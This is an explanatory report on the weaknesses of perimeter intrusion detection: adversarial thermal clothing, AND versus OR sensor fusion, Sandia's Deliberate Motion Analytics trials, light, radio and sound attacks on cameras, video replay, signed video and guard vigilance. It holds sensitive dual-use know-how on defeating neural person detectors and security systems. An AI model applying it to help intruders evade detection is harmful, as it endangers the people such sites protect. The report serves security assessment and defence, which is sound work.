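A site can back up its visible-light cameras with thermal cameras, radar or other sensors, so that an intruder who defeats one still has to defeat another. Thermal cameras barely register printed colours, but researchers have made clothing that hides its wearer from thermal detectors as well. How much a second sensor helps depends largely on how the system combines the two. Under one common rule, the system raises an alarm only when both sensors detect the intruder, which makes the pair easier to defeat than a single camera because fooling either sensor is enough.

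### Why printed patterns vanish in thermal video

A printed pattern works in visible light because its inks reflect different amounts of red, green and blue. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that a surface gives off, plus a little that the surface reflects from its surroundings. The total is

radiation = ε × σ × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × σ × S⁴

Here T is the temperature of the surface and S is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity, ε, is the share of the maximum possible radiation that the material gives off.

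A pattern printed on a shirt almost disappears in thermal video because most fabrics and inks have a similar, high emissivity. If the shirt is at 25°C, its surroundings are at 15°C, and two inks on it differ in emissivity by 0.02, their radiation differs by about 0.3 percent, as much as a temperature difference of 0.2°C would cause. By comparison, cooling part of the shirt by 5°C changes that part's radiation by about 6 percent. Dark ink can still warm up in strong sunlight and leave a faint trace.

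To fool a thermal detector, an attacker has to change the apparent temperature of parts of the body. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the published methods into those that heat or cool small areas and those that use insulating materials. As in attacks on colour cameras, the attacker's software searches for a pattern that lowers the detector's score for "person", but it arranges a limited number of warm or cool areas instead of choosing a colour for every pixel.

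### Patterns made of heat

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a board carrying small bulbs, which appear as bright spots in thermal video. In digital tests, the pattern reduced the average precision of YOLOv3 by 64 percent. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 30 percent, so blocking body heat accounts for nearly half of the effect. In the 2019 tests of a visible-light patch, by contrast, a patch of random noise accounted for less than a fifth of the effect. A physical version of the board also fooled YOLOv3, and the researchers report that it worked well against other detectors.

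A board covers only one side of the body. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) describes a garment with a pattern like a QR code, designed to work from several angles and when the cloth bends. The pattern confuses the detector, but a guard watching the thermal video would probably still see a human figure. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, therefore overstates the effect when it describes this clothing as concealing the wearer's thermal emissions. According to the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, the garment took seven people 15 days to make and looked strange in ordinary light.

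Their newer garment looks like ordinary clothing to a visible-light camera. They designed it on a three-dimensional computer model of a clothed person so the pattern would work from every direction. Clothes look different in thermal video by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, so the researchers photographed the same clothes in all four conditions and varied the model to match. The table shows the attack's success rate against YOLOv9 in physical tests.

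| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 80% | 77% |
| Same kind of patches, placed at random | 27% | 23% |

Most of the effect comes from the computed pattern, but random patches were far more effective here than random colours were in visible light, so some of the effect of thermal clothing seems to come from hiding heat. An assessor can check for this weakness without an adversarial pattern by repeating the staged crossings in heavily insulated everyday clothing.

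These success rates do not apply directly to a person at a distant fence, partly because thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than visible-light ones. Suppose a thermal camera has 512 rows and a vertical view of 30 degrees. At 30 metres, the standing test target in CPNI's guidance is 51 pixels tall, and a warm area 10 centimetres wide spans three pixels. At 60 metres, the target is 25 pixels tall and the warm area spans fewer than two. As with printed patterns, testers have to measure the effect at the site's own distances.

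### Clothing that works in both bands

If a site pairs visible-light and thermal cameras, an attacker may have to fool both. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that an attack's success against colour video is weak evidence that it would work against such a pair. They also review attacks designed for both cameras. In 2023, researchers published a single patch that can affect detectors in both bands. Clothing that the wearer can switch on by changing its temperature followed in 2025.

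Clothing that switches on complicates testing, because a system may detect the wearer reliably while the clothing is inactive and miss the same person a minute later, once it is active. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore call for tests that take activation into account. Such clothing is harder for an attacker to design, though, because the same garment needs both the right colours and the right heat pattern.

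A buyer cannot use separate tests of two cameras to work out how much protection the pair offers. Suppose a garment fools the visible-light detector in 70 percent of frames and the thermal detector in 80 percent. If the two fail independently, both miss the wearer in 56 percent of frames. If the garment's visible and thermal patterns both work best from the front, the detectors tend to fail together, and the figure could be as high as 70 percent. If they tend to fail at different moments, it could be as low as 50 percent. Testers should therefore record the same crossing with both cameras.

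### Either sensor or both

Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one alarm decision. The simplest rules let either sensor raise the alarm, which engineers call OR logic, or require both to respond, which they call AND logic. If two sensors detect an intruder with probabilities p and q, and their misses are independent, then

P(either) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

P(both) = p × q

The table shows how these rules perform when each sensor detects 90 percent of intruders, and when an attack cuts that rate to 10 percent for one or two sensors. It also includes a vote that requires two of three sensors to detect the intruder.

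| Rule | No attack | One sensor cut to 10% | Two sensors cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% | 1% |
| Two of three | 97% | 83% | 17% |

An intruder must defeat both sensors under the "either" rule, where one detection is enough to raise an alarm. The "both" rule requires both sensors to detect him, so he needs to defeat only the easier one, and adding a sensor gives him another way to avoid an alarm.

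Product descriptions may not make clear which rule a system uses. In some systems, a radar detects movement and turns a camera towards it, but the alarm sounds only if the camera's software confirms a person. This is a "both" rule, so clothing that fools the camera's software would defeat the whole system, however well the radar works. A buyer should ask whether each sensor can raise an alarm on its own.

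Vendors have a good reason to require confirmation. Suppose one sensor produces 12 nuisance alarms a day and the other 20. Under the "either" rule, the guard may receive all 32. If the sensors have to respond within 10 seconds of each other, and their nuisance alarms are unrelated, coincidences occur at a rate of

12 × 20 × 20 seconds / 86,400 seconds = 0.06 per day

or about one every 18 days. The 20 seconds cover the ten before an alarm and the ten after it. Blemel (2024), in *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction*, warns that adding sensors alone raises both cost and nuisance alarms. He works for a company that develops fusion software, but the arithmetic supports him wherever either sensor can raise an alarm.

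### When both sensors fail together

These calculations assume that the sensors fail independently, which real sensors rarely do. Suppose thick fog cuts the detection rates of a visible-light camera and a thermal camera from 90 to 40 percent each. The pair then detects 64 percent of intruders under the "either" rule, instead of 99 percent, and only 16 percent under the "both" rule. A radar would be a better partner in fog because its much longer waves pass through with little loss.

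Radar shares other weaknesses with cameras. It cannot detect a person behind a boulder or in a ditch, so a radar and a camera on the same mast can have the same blind spots. Most radars are also worse at detecting slow targets, as is motion detection software. A neural detector on thermal video would complement the radar better than that software would against a slow walker.

Shared causes affect nuisance alarms too. If deer trigger both sensors three times a day, the "both" rule passes on at least three alarms a day, instead of one every 18 days. Designers therefore look for sensors with different weaknesses and different sources of nuisance alarms. A buyer can check this by listing the conditions in which each sensor misses people and those in which it raises nuisance alarms, then looking for any that the sensors share.

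### Deliberate Motion Analytics

Sandia National Laboratories and the company Management Sciences developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), software that combines the outputs of commercial sensors, to avoid choosing between the two rules in advance. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) specifies three sensors for DMA's latest test site: a radar, a thermal camera with video analytics, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

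The software first joins reports from different sensors into tracks when their times and positions fit one moving object. If several explanations are possible, it keeps them all until further reports make one more likely. It then estimates the probability that a track shows deliberate movement towards the site, and raises an alarm if the evidence is strong enough. A camera that can turn and zoom then shows the guard what is at the track's position.

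*VMD fused radar* (Russell, Small and colleagues, 2018), a patent, describes a radar and video version in which the software bases the estimate on the number of reports in the track, the track's speed and direction, and whether one sensor or both produced the reports. Agreement between sensors strengthens the evidence, but enough reports from one sensor can still cause an alarm when the other has failed.

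An invented example shows how this differs from a fixed rule. Suppose only one new track in about 10,000 is a person, and each further report is five times as likely to come from a person as from a nuisance source. After eight reports, the odds are

5⁸ / 10,000 = 39 to 1

or about 97.5 percent in favour of a person. If a radar and a thermal camera each report once a second, this takes four seconds. If clothing fools the thermal camera's detector completely, the radar needs eight seconds to reach the same odds, so the attack delays the alarm instead of preventing it. Successive reports are not really independent, so a real system would need more of them.

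The delay matters for fast intruders. A person running at 4.3 metres per second covers about 17 metres in four seconds and 34 metres in eight. The alarm would come before the runner had crossed a zone 40 metres wide, but too late if the zone were only ten metres wide. Sandia's proposed layout for a small reactor has a clear zone of 40 metres, compared with nine metres in the traditional design.

### Detection results

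*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) Beyond the PIDs Fence Line* (Russell, 2021) reports tests in which DMA combined radar with video analytics on rough desert ground outside a fence. Volunteers crossed at different points along a 100-metre front.

| Movement | Detected | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.3 metres per second | 35 | 35 |
| Running at 3 metres per second or faster | 35 | 35 |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 35 | 35 |
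| Crawling on the belly | 35 | 35 |

The results in each row support a detection probability of at least 92 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The results for crawlers are much better than those Dabling and colleagues obtained with a single video system at medium contrast. Different ground, equipment and clothing could explain part of the difference.

A later trial imitated the perimeter of a small reactor. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that the system exceeded US Department of Energy requirements in 576 tests, on paths straight across the zone, on diagonals and at corners. A dragged aluminium sphere 30 centimetres across stood in for a belly crawler. The 2025 plan justifies the substitution by estimating that the sphere has an effective radar area of 0.07 square metres, against 0.1 for a crawling person, which makes it harder for radar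 to detect. But the sphere has no body heat or human shape, so tests with it cannot show how well a thermal camera or a neural detector finds a crawling person.

The clearest measurement of what fusion adds comes from tests of drone detection. Over 95 flights, Sandia compared each of three radars alone with the same radar combined with a receiver that picks up drones' radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25 percent of the drones and caused no nuisance alarms. The fourth column of the table shows the result of applying the "either" formula to the radar's and receiver's separate results.

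| Radar | Detected alone | Detected with fusion | "Either" formula | Nuisance alarms per day alone | Nuisance alarms per day with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 42% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| B | 54% | 67% | 66% | 509 | 4 |
| C | 80% | 88% | 85% | 33 | 2 |

The combined sensors detected about as many drones as they would have if either one could raise the alarm, but nuisance alarms fell by more than 90 percent. A fixed rule could not have achieved both. The best combination still missed about one drone in eight. The result might differ for people on the ground, who produce different signals and move among plants and animals.

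### Nuisance alarm results

During 28 hours of the 2021 desert trial, the radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms and the video analytics produced 143,211. At those rates, each radar alarm would have about 28 video alarms within 10 seconds of it, so requiring only that both sensors respond would have removed almost none of the radar's alarms. DMA also compares positions and movement, and it raised no nuisance alarms.

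Russell said it was premature to draw conclusions from so short a period. One camera was faulty or stood on an unstable tower, which inflated the video total. If nuisance alarms occur at random at a steady rate, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 a day, at 95 percent confidence, even with none in 28 hours. That would exceed the NRC's design goal of one per zone per day.

Other trials lasted longer. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, summarizes results from four places, including the desert.

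| Setting | Period | Nuisance alarms from the sensors | Nuisance alarms from DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two fences, 2015 | 6 months | Over 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert outside a fence | 28 hours | Over 150,000 | 0 |
| Lake shore, winter 2022 | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife |
| Outside a fence, rainy season 2022 | 15 days | Thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | None from rain, fewer than 1 a day from birds |

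The six-month result is the strongest evidence that the software can filter out weather, but it comes from a test between two fences, where large animals seldom go. On the lake shore, wildlife kept DMA from meeting the Department of Energy's limit. DMA also fell short in detecting runners, and the team concluded that it needed a faster sensor for them.

*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2023) describes another trial, in which animals caused all 20 nuisance alarms over 23.9 days, or 0.8 a day. This is probably a limit of the method as well as of the equipment, because a coyote, unlike rain or blowing grass, may travel steadily towards a building. Requiring the video analytics to confirm a human shape would remove many of these alarms, but it would also bring back the weakness of the "both" rule.

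Sandia and Management Sciences produced all of these results for their own system. Russell writes that the NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to look for weaknesses the earlier tests had not revealed, and Sandia scheduled the assessment to be completed in June 2026.

### What a rule about purposeful movement assumes

A rule of this kind assumes that an intruder leaves a continuous track and moves towards the site at a human pace. This is reasonable for anyone who crosses directly, but less certain for someone whose movement is interrupted or indirect, because their track can look more like those the software has to ignore.

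However, an intruder has to approach eventually, and a slower approach gives the sensors more time to collect evidence. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) describes a design that postpones a decision when more information may arrive. The patent also gives a track more weight as it gets closer to the inner fence. Whether that is enough depends on how long the sensors can follow the person without losing the track. Walkers, runners and crawlers on straight paths all satisfy the assumption of deliberate motion, so 35 detections in 35 attempts do not test it.

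Some threats do not involve an approach, as when a person stays at the outer fence to damage it or leave something there. A prison also has to detect people moving outwards. Before buying such a system, the operator should list the movements that must trigger an alarm and have each one tested.

### Losing a sensor that covers the whole site

Fusion can also concentrate risk in a few devices. For a square site with sides of 400 metres, Sandia's traditional design uses 17 separate sectors, 34 microwave sensors and 17 cameras. The DMA design, which Sandia estimates costs 40 percent less, has no sectors because its sensors cover all directions from a few positions. A failed sensor could therefore weaken detection along much of the perimeter, whereas a failure in the traditional design usually leaves a gap in one sector.

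In *Topical Report for DMA*, a presentation on how the system fits US nuclear regulations, Horowitz (2026) raises the loss of a sensor as an open design question. A single act could remove a sensor, and although the loss might itself serve as an alarm, the guards would not know which direction the attack was coming from. Current NRC guidance recommends 100-metre zones, partly so that guards can see where an alarm came from. Horowitz expects the question to affect whether the NRC accepts the design.

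A network fault or cyberattack can affect several sensors without anyone touching them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber Physical Attack* (2026) describes a tabletop exercise on three reactor designs in which cyberattacks preceded the physical attack. The planners considered effects such as cameras that no longer detected the intruder and a perimeter system that stopped detecting. If sensors share a network, a power supply or a fusion computer, the operator should test what the guards see when that shared part fails.

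## How can the camera or its video feed be attacked?

An attacker who controls a camera or the site's network can change the video before it reaches the software or the guard. This attacker can be anywhere, and could show the guard a recording of an empty sterile zone while an intruder crosses it. An attacker near a camera can also aim light, radio waves or sound at it so that it records a false picture. In published experiments, such interference has prevented detectors from finding objects, but mostly at close range.

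### Dazzling light and false images in the lens

A bright lamp or laser aimed at a camera fills its pixels with charge, as low sun does. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is easy to do but also easy to notice, because much of the picture changes suddenly. In bright surroundings, the glare drops off quickly around the light source, so parts of the scene can stay visible.

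An attacker can dazzle a camera with near-infrared light, which people cannot see but ordinary image sensors detect. By day, most colour cameras block this light with a filter. At night, many move the filter aside to use an infrared lamp, so an attacker can dazzle them without anyone nearby noticing, although the guard still sees the glare on the screen. A near-infrared source has little effect on a thermal camera.

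Light can also create a false image in a part of the picture away from its source. Some of the light that enters a lens reflects between the pieces of glass and forms faint shapes called ghosts. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) projected patterns into these ghosts to make software mistake one object for another. The camera's automatic exposure made the attack easier because it darkened the real scene in response to the extra light.

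The pattern loses detail quickly with distance. The ghost could hold a grid of 32 by 32 blocks at one metre, but only two by two at five. An attacker who knew the camera but not the software could make the software misread one road sign as another in about a third of attempts at up to three metres, 10 percent at four metres and none at five. Patterns designed for the specific software did better. Outdoors, at about four metres, they succeeded in 51 percent of attempts at dusk and 43 percent at night, but never at noon.

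Man and colleagues also attacked an indoor security camera from one metre, and every attempt succeeded. However, the camera was filming six pictures on a monitor, and the software had no class for people, so the researchers used items such as sunglasses and sweatshirts. To hide an intruder, the ghost would have to cover him almost completely and follow him as he moved. A lens hood keeps out some stray light but can narrow the view.

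### Light timed against the shutter

Most modern cameras use a CMOS sensor, which usually has a rolling shutter, meaning it exposes and reads the picture row by row. If a light flashes quickly enough, each flash brightens only the rows that the sensor is exposing at that moment, so the picture shows bright bands instead of general glare. The bands disturb the edges that a neural detector relies on.

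Exposure time limits how narrow the bands can be. Suppose the 1,080-row camera in the earlier examples takes 25 frames per second, so it starts a new row about every 37 microseconds. With a daytime exposure of 200 microseconds, a very short flash affects only the five or six rows being exposed at that moment. At night, if the exposure is 1/25 second, about 1,080 rows are exposed at once, so the same flash brightens the whole picture as ordinary dazzle, which is easier to notice.

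Köhler and colleagues produced such bands on all seven CMOS cameras they tested, including a surveillance dome. A global-shutter camera, which exposes all its rows together, showed none. To measure the effect on detectors, they recorded the bands in a dark enclosure and added them to stored driving and surveillance videos. At the strongest setting, the bands hid up to 90 percent of objects from a fast detector called SSD and up to 65 percent from Faster R-CNN.

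These figures probably overstate the number of missed alarms. The researchers counted an object as hidden if no new box had an intersection over union above 0.5 with its original box. A person whose box had shrunk to the upper body could count as hidden and still trigger an alarm. The attacker also cannot see the video, so the bands fall at random heights and often move from frame to frame. If a detector still finds a person in 35 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the 5-of-10 rule described earlier confirms the person in about 58 percent of seven-second crossings.

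The enclosure tests also leave open how far away an attacker could stand and still keep the light on a small lens.

### Electromagnetic interference

Wires and circuits inside a camera can act as antennas. If radio waves induce a voltage in them, the camera cannot distinguish that voltage from the signal produced by light. The attacker does not need a clear view of the lens, and a guard may not see any lamp or glare in the picture.

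Older CCD sensors, which some professional and military cameras still use, are especially exposed. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) explain that a CCD passes the charge from every pixel through shared circuits to a single amplifier, which also amplifies any interference picked up on the way. They showed that an attacker could change the brightness of individual pixels and disrupt a barcode reader, but could not control where the injected pattern appeared in the frame without access to the video.

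In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) went further and inserted whole grey or colour pictures into the video of 15 CCD cameras, nine of them analogue surveillance cameras. They added false people to 60 dark scenes, and three detectors reported them every time. At a fence, this would cause false alarms rather than hide anyone, but enough false alarms could lead guards to distrust the system. The researchers ran these tests from seven centimetres away. The effect on brightness weakened steadily as they increased the distance to 60 centimetres, and they saw no similar effect on CMOS cameras.

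CMOS cameras have a different weak point, the connection that carries the picture from the sensor to the camera's processor. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (*GlitchHiker*, 2023) found that interference can damage some rows of data there. In the camera board they studied most closely, the processor discards a damaged row and puts the next one in its place. The sensor's colour filters alternate from row to row, so the processor then assigns the wrong colours to every row below the missing one, until another row goes missing. This produces a purple stripe across the picture.

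The attack worked on eight cameras at distances of up to about 30 centimetres, though the limit for one internet-connected camera was about three centimetres. With a single stripe, the average success rate against four object detectors ranged from 83 to 98.5 percent, but an attack counted as successful if it hid, created or changed at least one object. Street scenes contain many objects, which makes success by this measure more likely. If a picture shows ten objects and each has a 15 percent chance of disappearing, at least one disappears in about 80 percent of pictures. With the same chance per object, a lone intruder would be hidden in only 15 percent of pictures.

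Anyone within 30 centimetres of a camera could usually cover it or turn it away. Interference might still appeal to an insider, because it leaves no mark and stops when the attacker switches off the device. Better equipment may extend the range, as Jiang and colleagues expect. Metal shielding reduces the effect, but all 15 cameras in the CCD tests were vulnerable despite their metal cases.

Research on attacks is ahead of research on defences. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a further, previously undocumented effect on CMOS sensors. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, calls for less work on finding other vulnerable devices and more on theory and defences.

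### Sound

Some cameras measure their own movement with tiny motion sensors and shift the lens or the image to cancel it. Sound at the right pitch can make the moving parts of these sensors vibrate, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs a still scene. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with an attack called Poltergeist. *Banshee* (2026) lists a smartphone as its test platform.

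The blur can make an object appear twice. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) explains that a vibrating image moves slowest at the two ends of its swing. If the exposure spans many swings, the image spends half the time in the outermost 29 percent of its travel, which produces two overlapping copies. Lens stabilisers typically reach their limit at shifts of 1 to 3 percent of the picture's width. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, that is 19 to 58 pixels, while a person 30 metres away in the earlier examples is about 34 pixels wide.

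Many fixed cameras have no stabiliser, but sound can also shake the camera itself. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) measured the share of detections that kept a confidence of at least 0.5 while sound played. This share dropped by nearly 10 percent at the most disruptive pitches, which probably matched natural vibrations of the camera housing. A drop of that size would seldom stop a tracker from confirming a person, unless the person was already hard to detect.

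Newer attacks use sound for more than blurring the image. *Banshee* describes using sound to push a drone's stabilised camera mount in a chosen direction until the tracker loses its target or follows another. *TPatch* (2024) combines sound with a printed pattern that is meant to work only while the sound blurs the picture, which complicates testing in the same way as clothing that can be switched on. However, *TPatch* notes that the required blur may be hard to produce outside the laboratory.

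### What these tests leave unknown about site cameras

Many of these experiments used dashboard cameras, drones, phones or bare circuit boards, often aimed at a monitor. A perimeter camera usually sits several metres up a pole and may have a heavier housing, a longer lens and cables that run for tens of metres. The housing and height probably make interference harder, but a long cable could pick up radio waves that a small camera would not.

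A fixed camera is easier to aim at than one on a moving car, and an attacker can return to it on many nights. An assessor therefore cannot tell from published success rates whether a particular site camera is more or less vulnerable than the laboratory cameras. The assessor could find out only by testing the same model in the housing used at the site, at distances an attacker could reach.

### Replacing the video

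An attacker who gains control of a camera, a network link or a video server can freeze the picture, replay an old recording or edit the live video. The effect depends on where the analytics software runs.

| Where the attacker replaces the video | Analytics inside the camera | Analytics at the alarm station |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the camera, before the analytics | No alarm | No alarm |
| On the network | Alarm, but the guard sees an empty strip | No alarm |
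| At the guard's display | Alarm, but the guard sees an empty strip | Alarm, but the guard sees an empty strip |

The table assumes that the attacker leaves the alarm messages alone. An alarm that gets through still does little good if the guard checks it against a replayed clip and dismisses it as a nuisance alarm. In the formula for system detection, the attack leaves the chance of sensing unchanged but brings the chance of correct assessment close to zero. A site can protect itself by requiring a patrol, or a check with another sensor, when alarms recur but the video shows nothing.

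### Documented compromises of surveillance cameras

The best-documented cases involve spying through cameras or disabling them. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain and allied countries warned that Russian military intelligence had targeted internet-connected cameras near Ukrainian border crossings, military sites and railway stations, probably to follow aid shipments. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission described a 2021 breach that let an intruder watch more than 150,000 live feeds from one company's customers. The US Department of Justice charged two people over a 2017 attack that took over about 123 computers running police surveillance cameras in Washington.

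None of these official accounts describes anyone showing a guard a false picture. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because a successful replay gives staff no reason to investigate.

Attackers often get in through basic weaknesses. *EM Eye* (Long, 2024) lists published examples, including default passwords, guessable four-digit passwords, and unencrypted video. It also shows that someone can spy without breaking in, by reconstructing a camera's picture from its stray radio emissions, in many cases from more than two metres away. This does not change what the guard sees.

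Spying on the video can still help an attacker prepare a later intrusion. The attacker can see where the camera's view ends and when guards pass, and can record footage for a replay. Access to the video could also make the physical attacks more effective, since most studies of them assumed that the attacker could not see it. Köhler and colleagues note that an attacker who could see the video could learn to time the light so that the bands fall on a chosen object.

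### Noticing a false or damaged picture

Many cameras and video systems have a tamper alarm, which compares the current view with a stored one. It goes off if the picture becomes much brighter or darker, if fixed features such as fence posts shift in the picture, or if fine detail disappears, as when someone covers or defocuses the lens. Fog and dusk cause some of the same changes, so the installer again has to balance missed tampering against unwanted alarms.

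Such checks work much better against crude attacks. Köhler and colleagues compared consecutive frames and set the threshold high enough to avoid false alerts. In the worst case they tested, the check caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 percent of the attacks that used narrow bands. Their videos came from moving cars, where the whole scene changes between frames. A fixed camera at a quiet fence could use a much lower threshold, so it would probably catch more of the narrow-band attacks.

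They also trained a small addition to the detector to recognise the bands, and it classified about 99 percent of test frames correctly. Depending on the detector, it made between zero and 11 false alerts in 3,560 frames. Even one false alert in 3,560 frames would mean about 120 a day for a camera running at five frames per second, so a site would have to require several alerts in a row before acting.

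Ren and colleagues suggest detecting electromagnetic attacks on CCD cameras by monitoring the covered pixels at the edge of the sensor. No light reaches these pixels, so an unusual signal from them points to interference. They also tried two programs that look for forged areas in pictures. One often missed the inserted images, while the other detected them well.

Software can easily recognise a frozen picture, because random noise makes each frame from a live camera slightly different even when nothing moves. A replayed recording also contains this noise, so the software has to look for other signs, such as a repeated sequence, missing frame numbers or a sudden change in delay. The operator can also switch on a lamp at a random moment and check that it lights up in the video. A recording made in advance won't show this change, although an attacker who edits the live video might imitate it.

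Signed video gives stronger protection against tampering with the feed on the network. ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for connecting security equipment, has published a method called media signing. The camera calculates a short fingerprint of the video data and signs it with a secret key that stays inside the camera. The receiver recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone altered even one frame on the way, the two fingerprints won't match.

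An old recording can still carry a valid signature, so the receiver must also check that the signed time is current. It must do this live, while the guard is watching, because a check made when the video is exported as evidence weeks later is too late to stop an intruder. Signing also fails if an attacker who controls the camera can make it sign false video.

A signature also doesn't protect against attacks that use light, sound or radio waves, because the camera signs the picture after the attack has altered it. Man and colleagues make this point about attacks on sensors in general, and Zhang and colleagues report that their interference altered raw images without triggering ordinary digital integrity checks.

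Comparing the video with another sensor can reveal both kinds of attack. If a radar tracks something across the sterile zone while the video shows an empty strip, one of them is wrong. Köhler and colleagues warn that a system cannot easily work out which of two conflicting sensors to rely on. A self-driving car has to decide immediately, but a site can send someone to look. The comparison works only if the second sensor does not depend on the same compromised network or server.

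### The UK's cyber assurance scheme

Britain's Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems (CAPSS) scheme tests how well security products resist cyberattack. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) runs the scheme and wrote its standard with the National Cyber Security Centre. Cameras, video management systems and perimeter detection systems are all eligible. According to NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide* (2025), an independent laboratory evaluates each product as a pass or a fail, a process that takes six to 12 months on average.

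The laboratory checks that the product's defences work as the manufacturer claims, and the evaluation also covers how the manufacturer develops the product and fixes flaws. NPSA's *Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems (CAPSS)* (2024) gives examples of the questions involved, including who can change the settings, whether the product encrypts its data, how it limits the effect of an attempt to overload it, and whether it keeps reliable logs. These questions are directly relevant to replay and feed substitution, but they do not cover light, sound or radio waves aimed at the image sensor.

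NPSA states that CAPSS covers only a product's cyber defences, so it does not assess whether the product detects intruders. NPSA tells sites to choose a product that has also passed a functional evaluation, where one exists, or to test the product themselves.

A pass may also cover less of an installation than the buyer expects. NPSA separates the core product, which the laboratory assesses, from peripheral devices that connect to it. If the core product is a video management system, the laboratory checks that a camera can connect to it securely, but the camera has no assurance unless it has passed separately. The catalogue entry lists what the evaluation covered and which version of the standard applied. Each recent version stays in use for about six years, so a product on sale in late 2026 may have passed the 2021 version.

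Every product that passes comes with instructions or tools for setting it up securely, and a site that ignores them does not have a CAPSS-compliant system. The assurance is due for renewal every two years, and the product is fully re-evaluated after six. Manufacturers may fix flaws and add functions between reviews, and an update that keeps the product's cyber assurance could still change how well its analytics detect people.

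## Can a guard or a second AI model be relied on to check alarms?

Even when the video is genuine and the alarm arrives on time, the system stops nobody unless a guard accepts the alarm as real. Guards tend to dismiss some true alarms because almost all the alarms they check have harmless causes. A second AI model can do some of the checking, but if it wrongly discards an alarm, no guard sees the video.

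### One real alarm among 7,300

Suppose a site has one real intrusion a year and 20 nuisance alarms a day, or 7,300 a year, from causes such as animals and shadows. If the system detects the intrusion, one in 7,301 alarms is real. A guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.99 percent of the time but would miss the intruder. If five guards shared the work, each would see a real intrusion about once every five years.

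Checking the video helps, but most patrols can still be sent to nuisance alarms. If guards recognize 90 percent of real intruders and mistake 1 percent of nuisance alarms for intruders, they would send patrols to 73 nuisance alarms a year and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Only about 1.2 percent of patrols would find an intruder, so the patrols may stop hurrying too.

Baltimore's city schools have a similar imbalance with walk-through weapon scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30 percent of the 14,000 people who pass through them each morning trigger an alert, or roughly 4,200 alerts a day. Nearly all come from items such as laptops and drink containers, and the schools detected no weapons in a school year.

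### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists study this problem by having people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, that appears in only some of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Real alarms in the example above are about 70 times rarer than one in 100.

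When targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before they report one, and they look at fewer objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Training does not remove the effect, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners.

An alarm clip is easier to check than a cluttered X-ray if the software marks where to look, so a guard's miss rate may well be lower than 30 percent. But a guard who demands strong evidence could still dismiss a dim or half-hidden figure.

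*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* reports that there is little research on how well people monitor security cameras. *Looking for trouble* summarizes an experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watched video from prison cameras for suspicious events. They detected 83 percent of the events with four monitors, 84 percent with nine and 64 percent with 16. A system that shows only the camera with the alarm avoids this problem, unless several alarms arrive together.

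Detection also declines with time on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which it fell by 15 percent within 30 minutes of monotonous work, which fits CPNI's advice to limit monitoring shifts to 20 minutes.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only with short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also increased false alarms.

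A site could imitate these bursts by staging intrusions. With one staged intrusion a day, about 5 percent of alarms would show a person in the zone, and the site could measure how many of those alarms the guards judge correctly. It is less certain that the guards would improve. In medical screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

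### Distrust and provoked alarms

Frequent false alarms can also make people trust the whole system less. They then respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to alarm thresholds that designers set very low to avoid missing anything.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people followed warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the warnings were less affected when the system missed a hazard. A guard is less able to ignore alarms, because he can't watch every camera himself.

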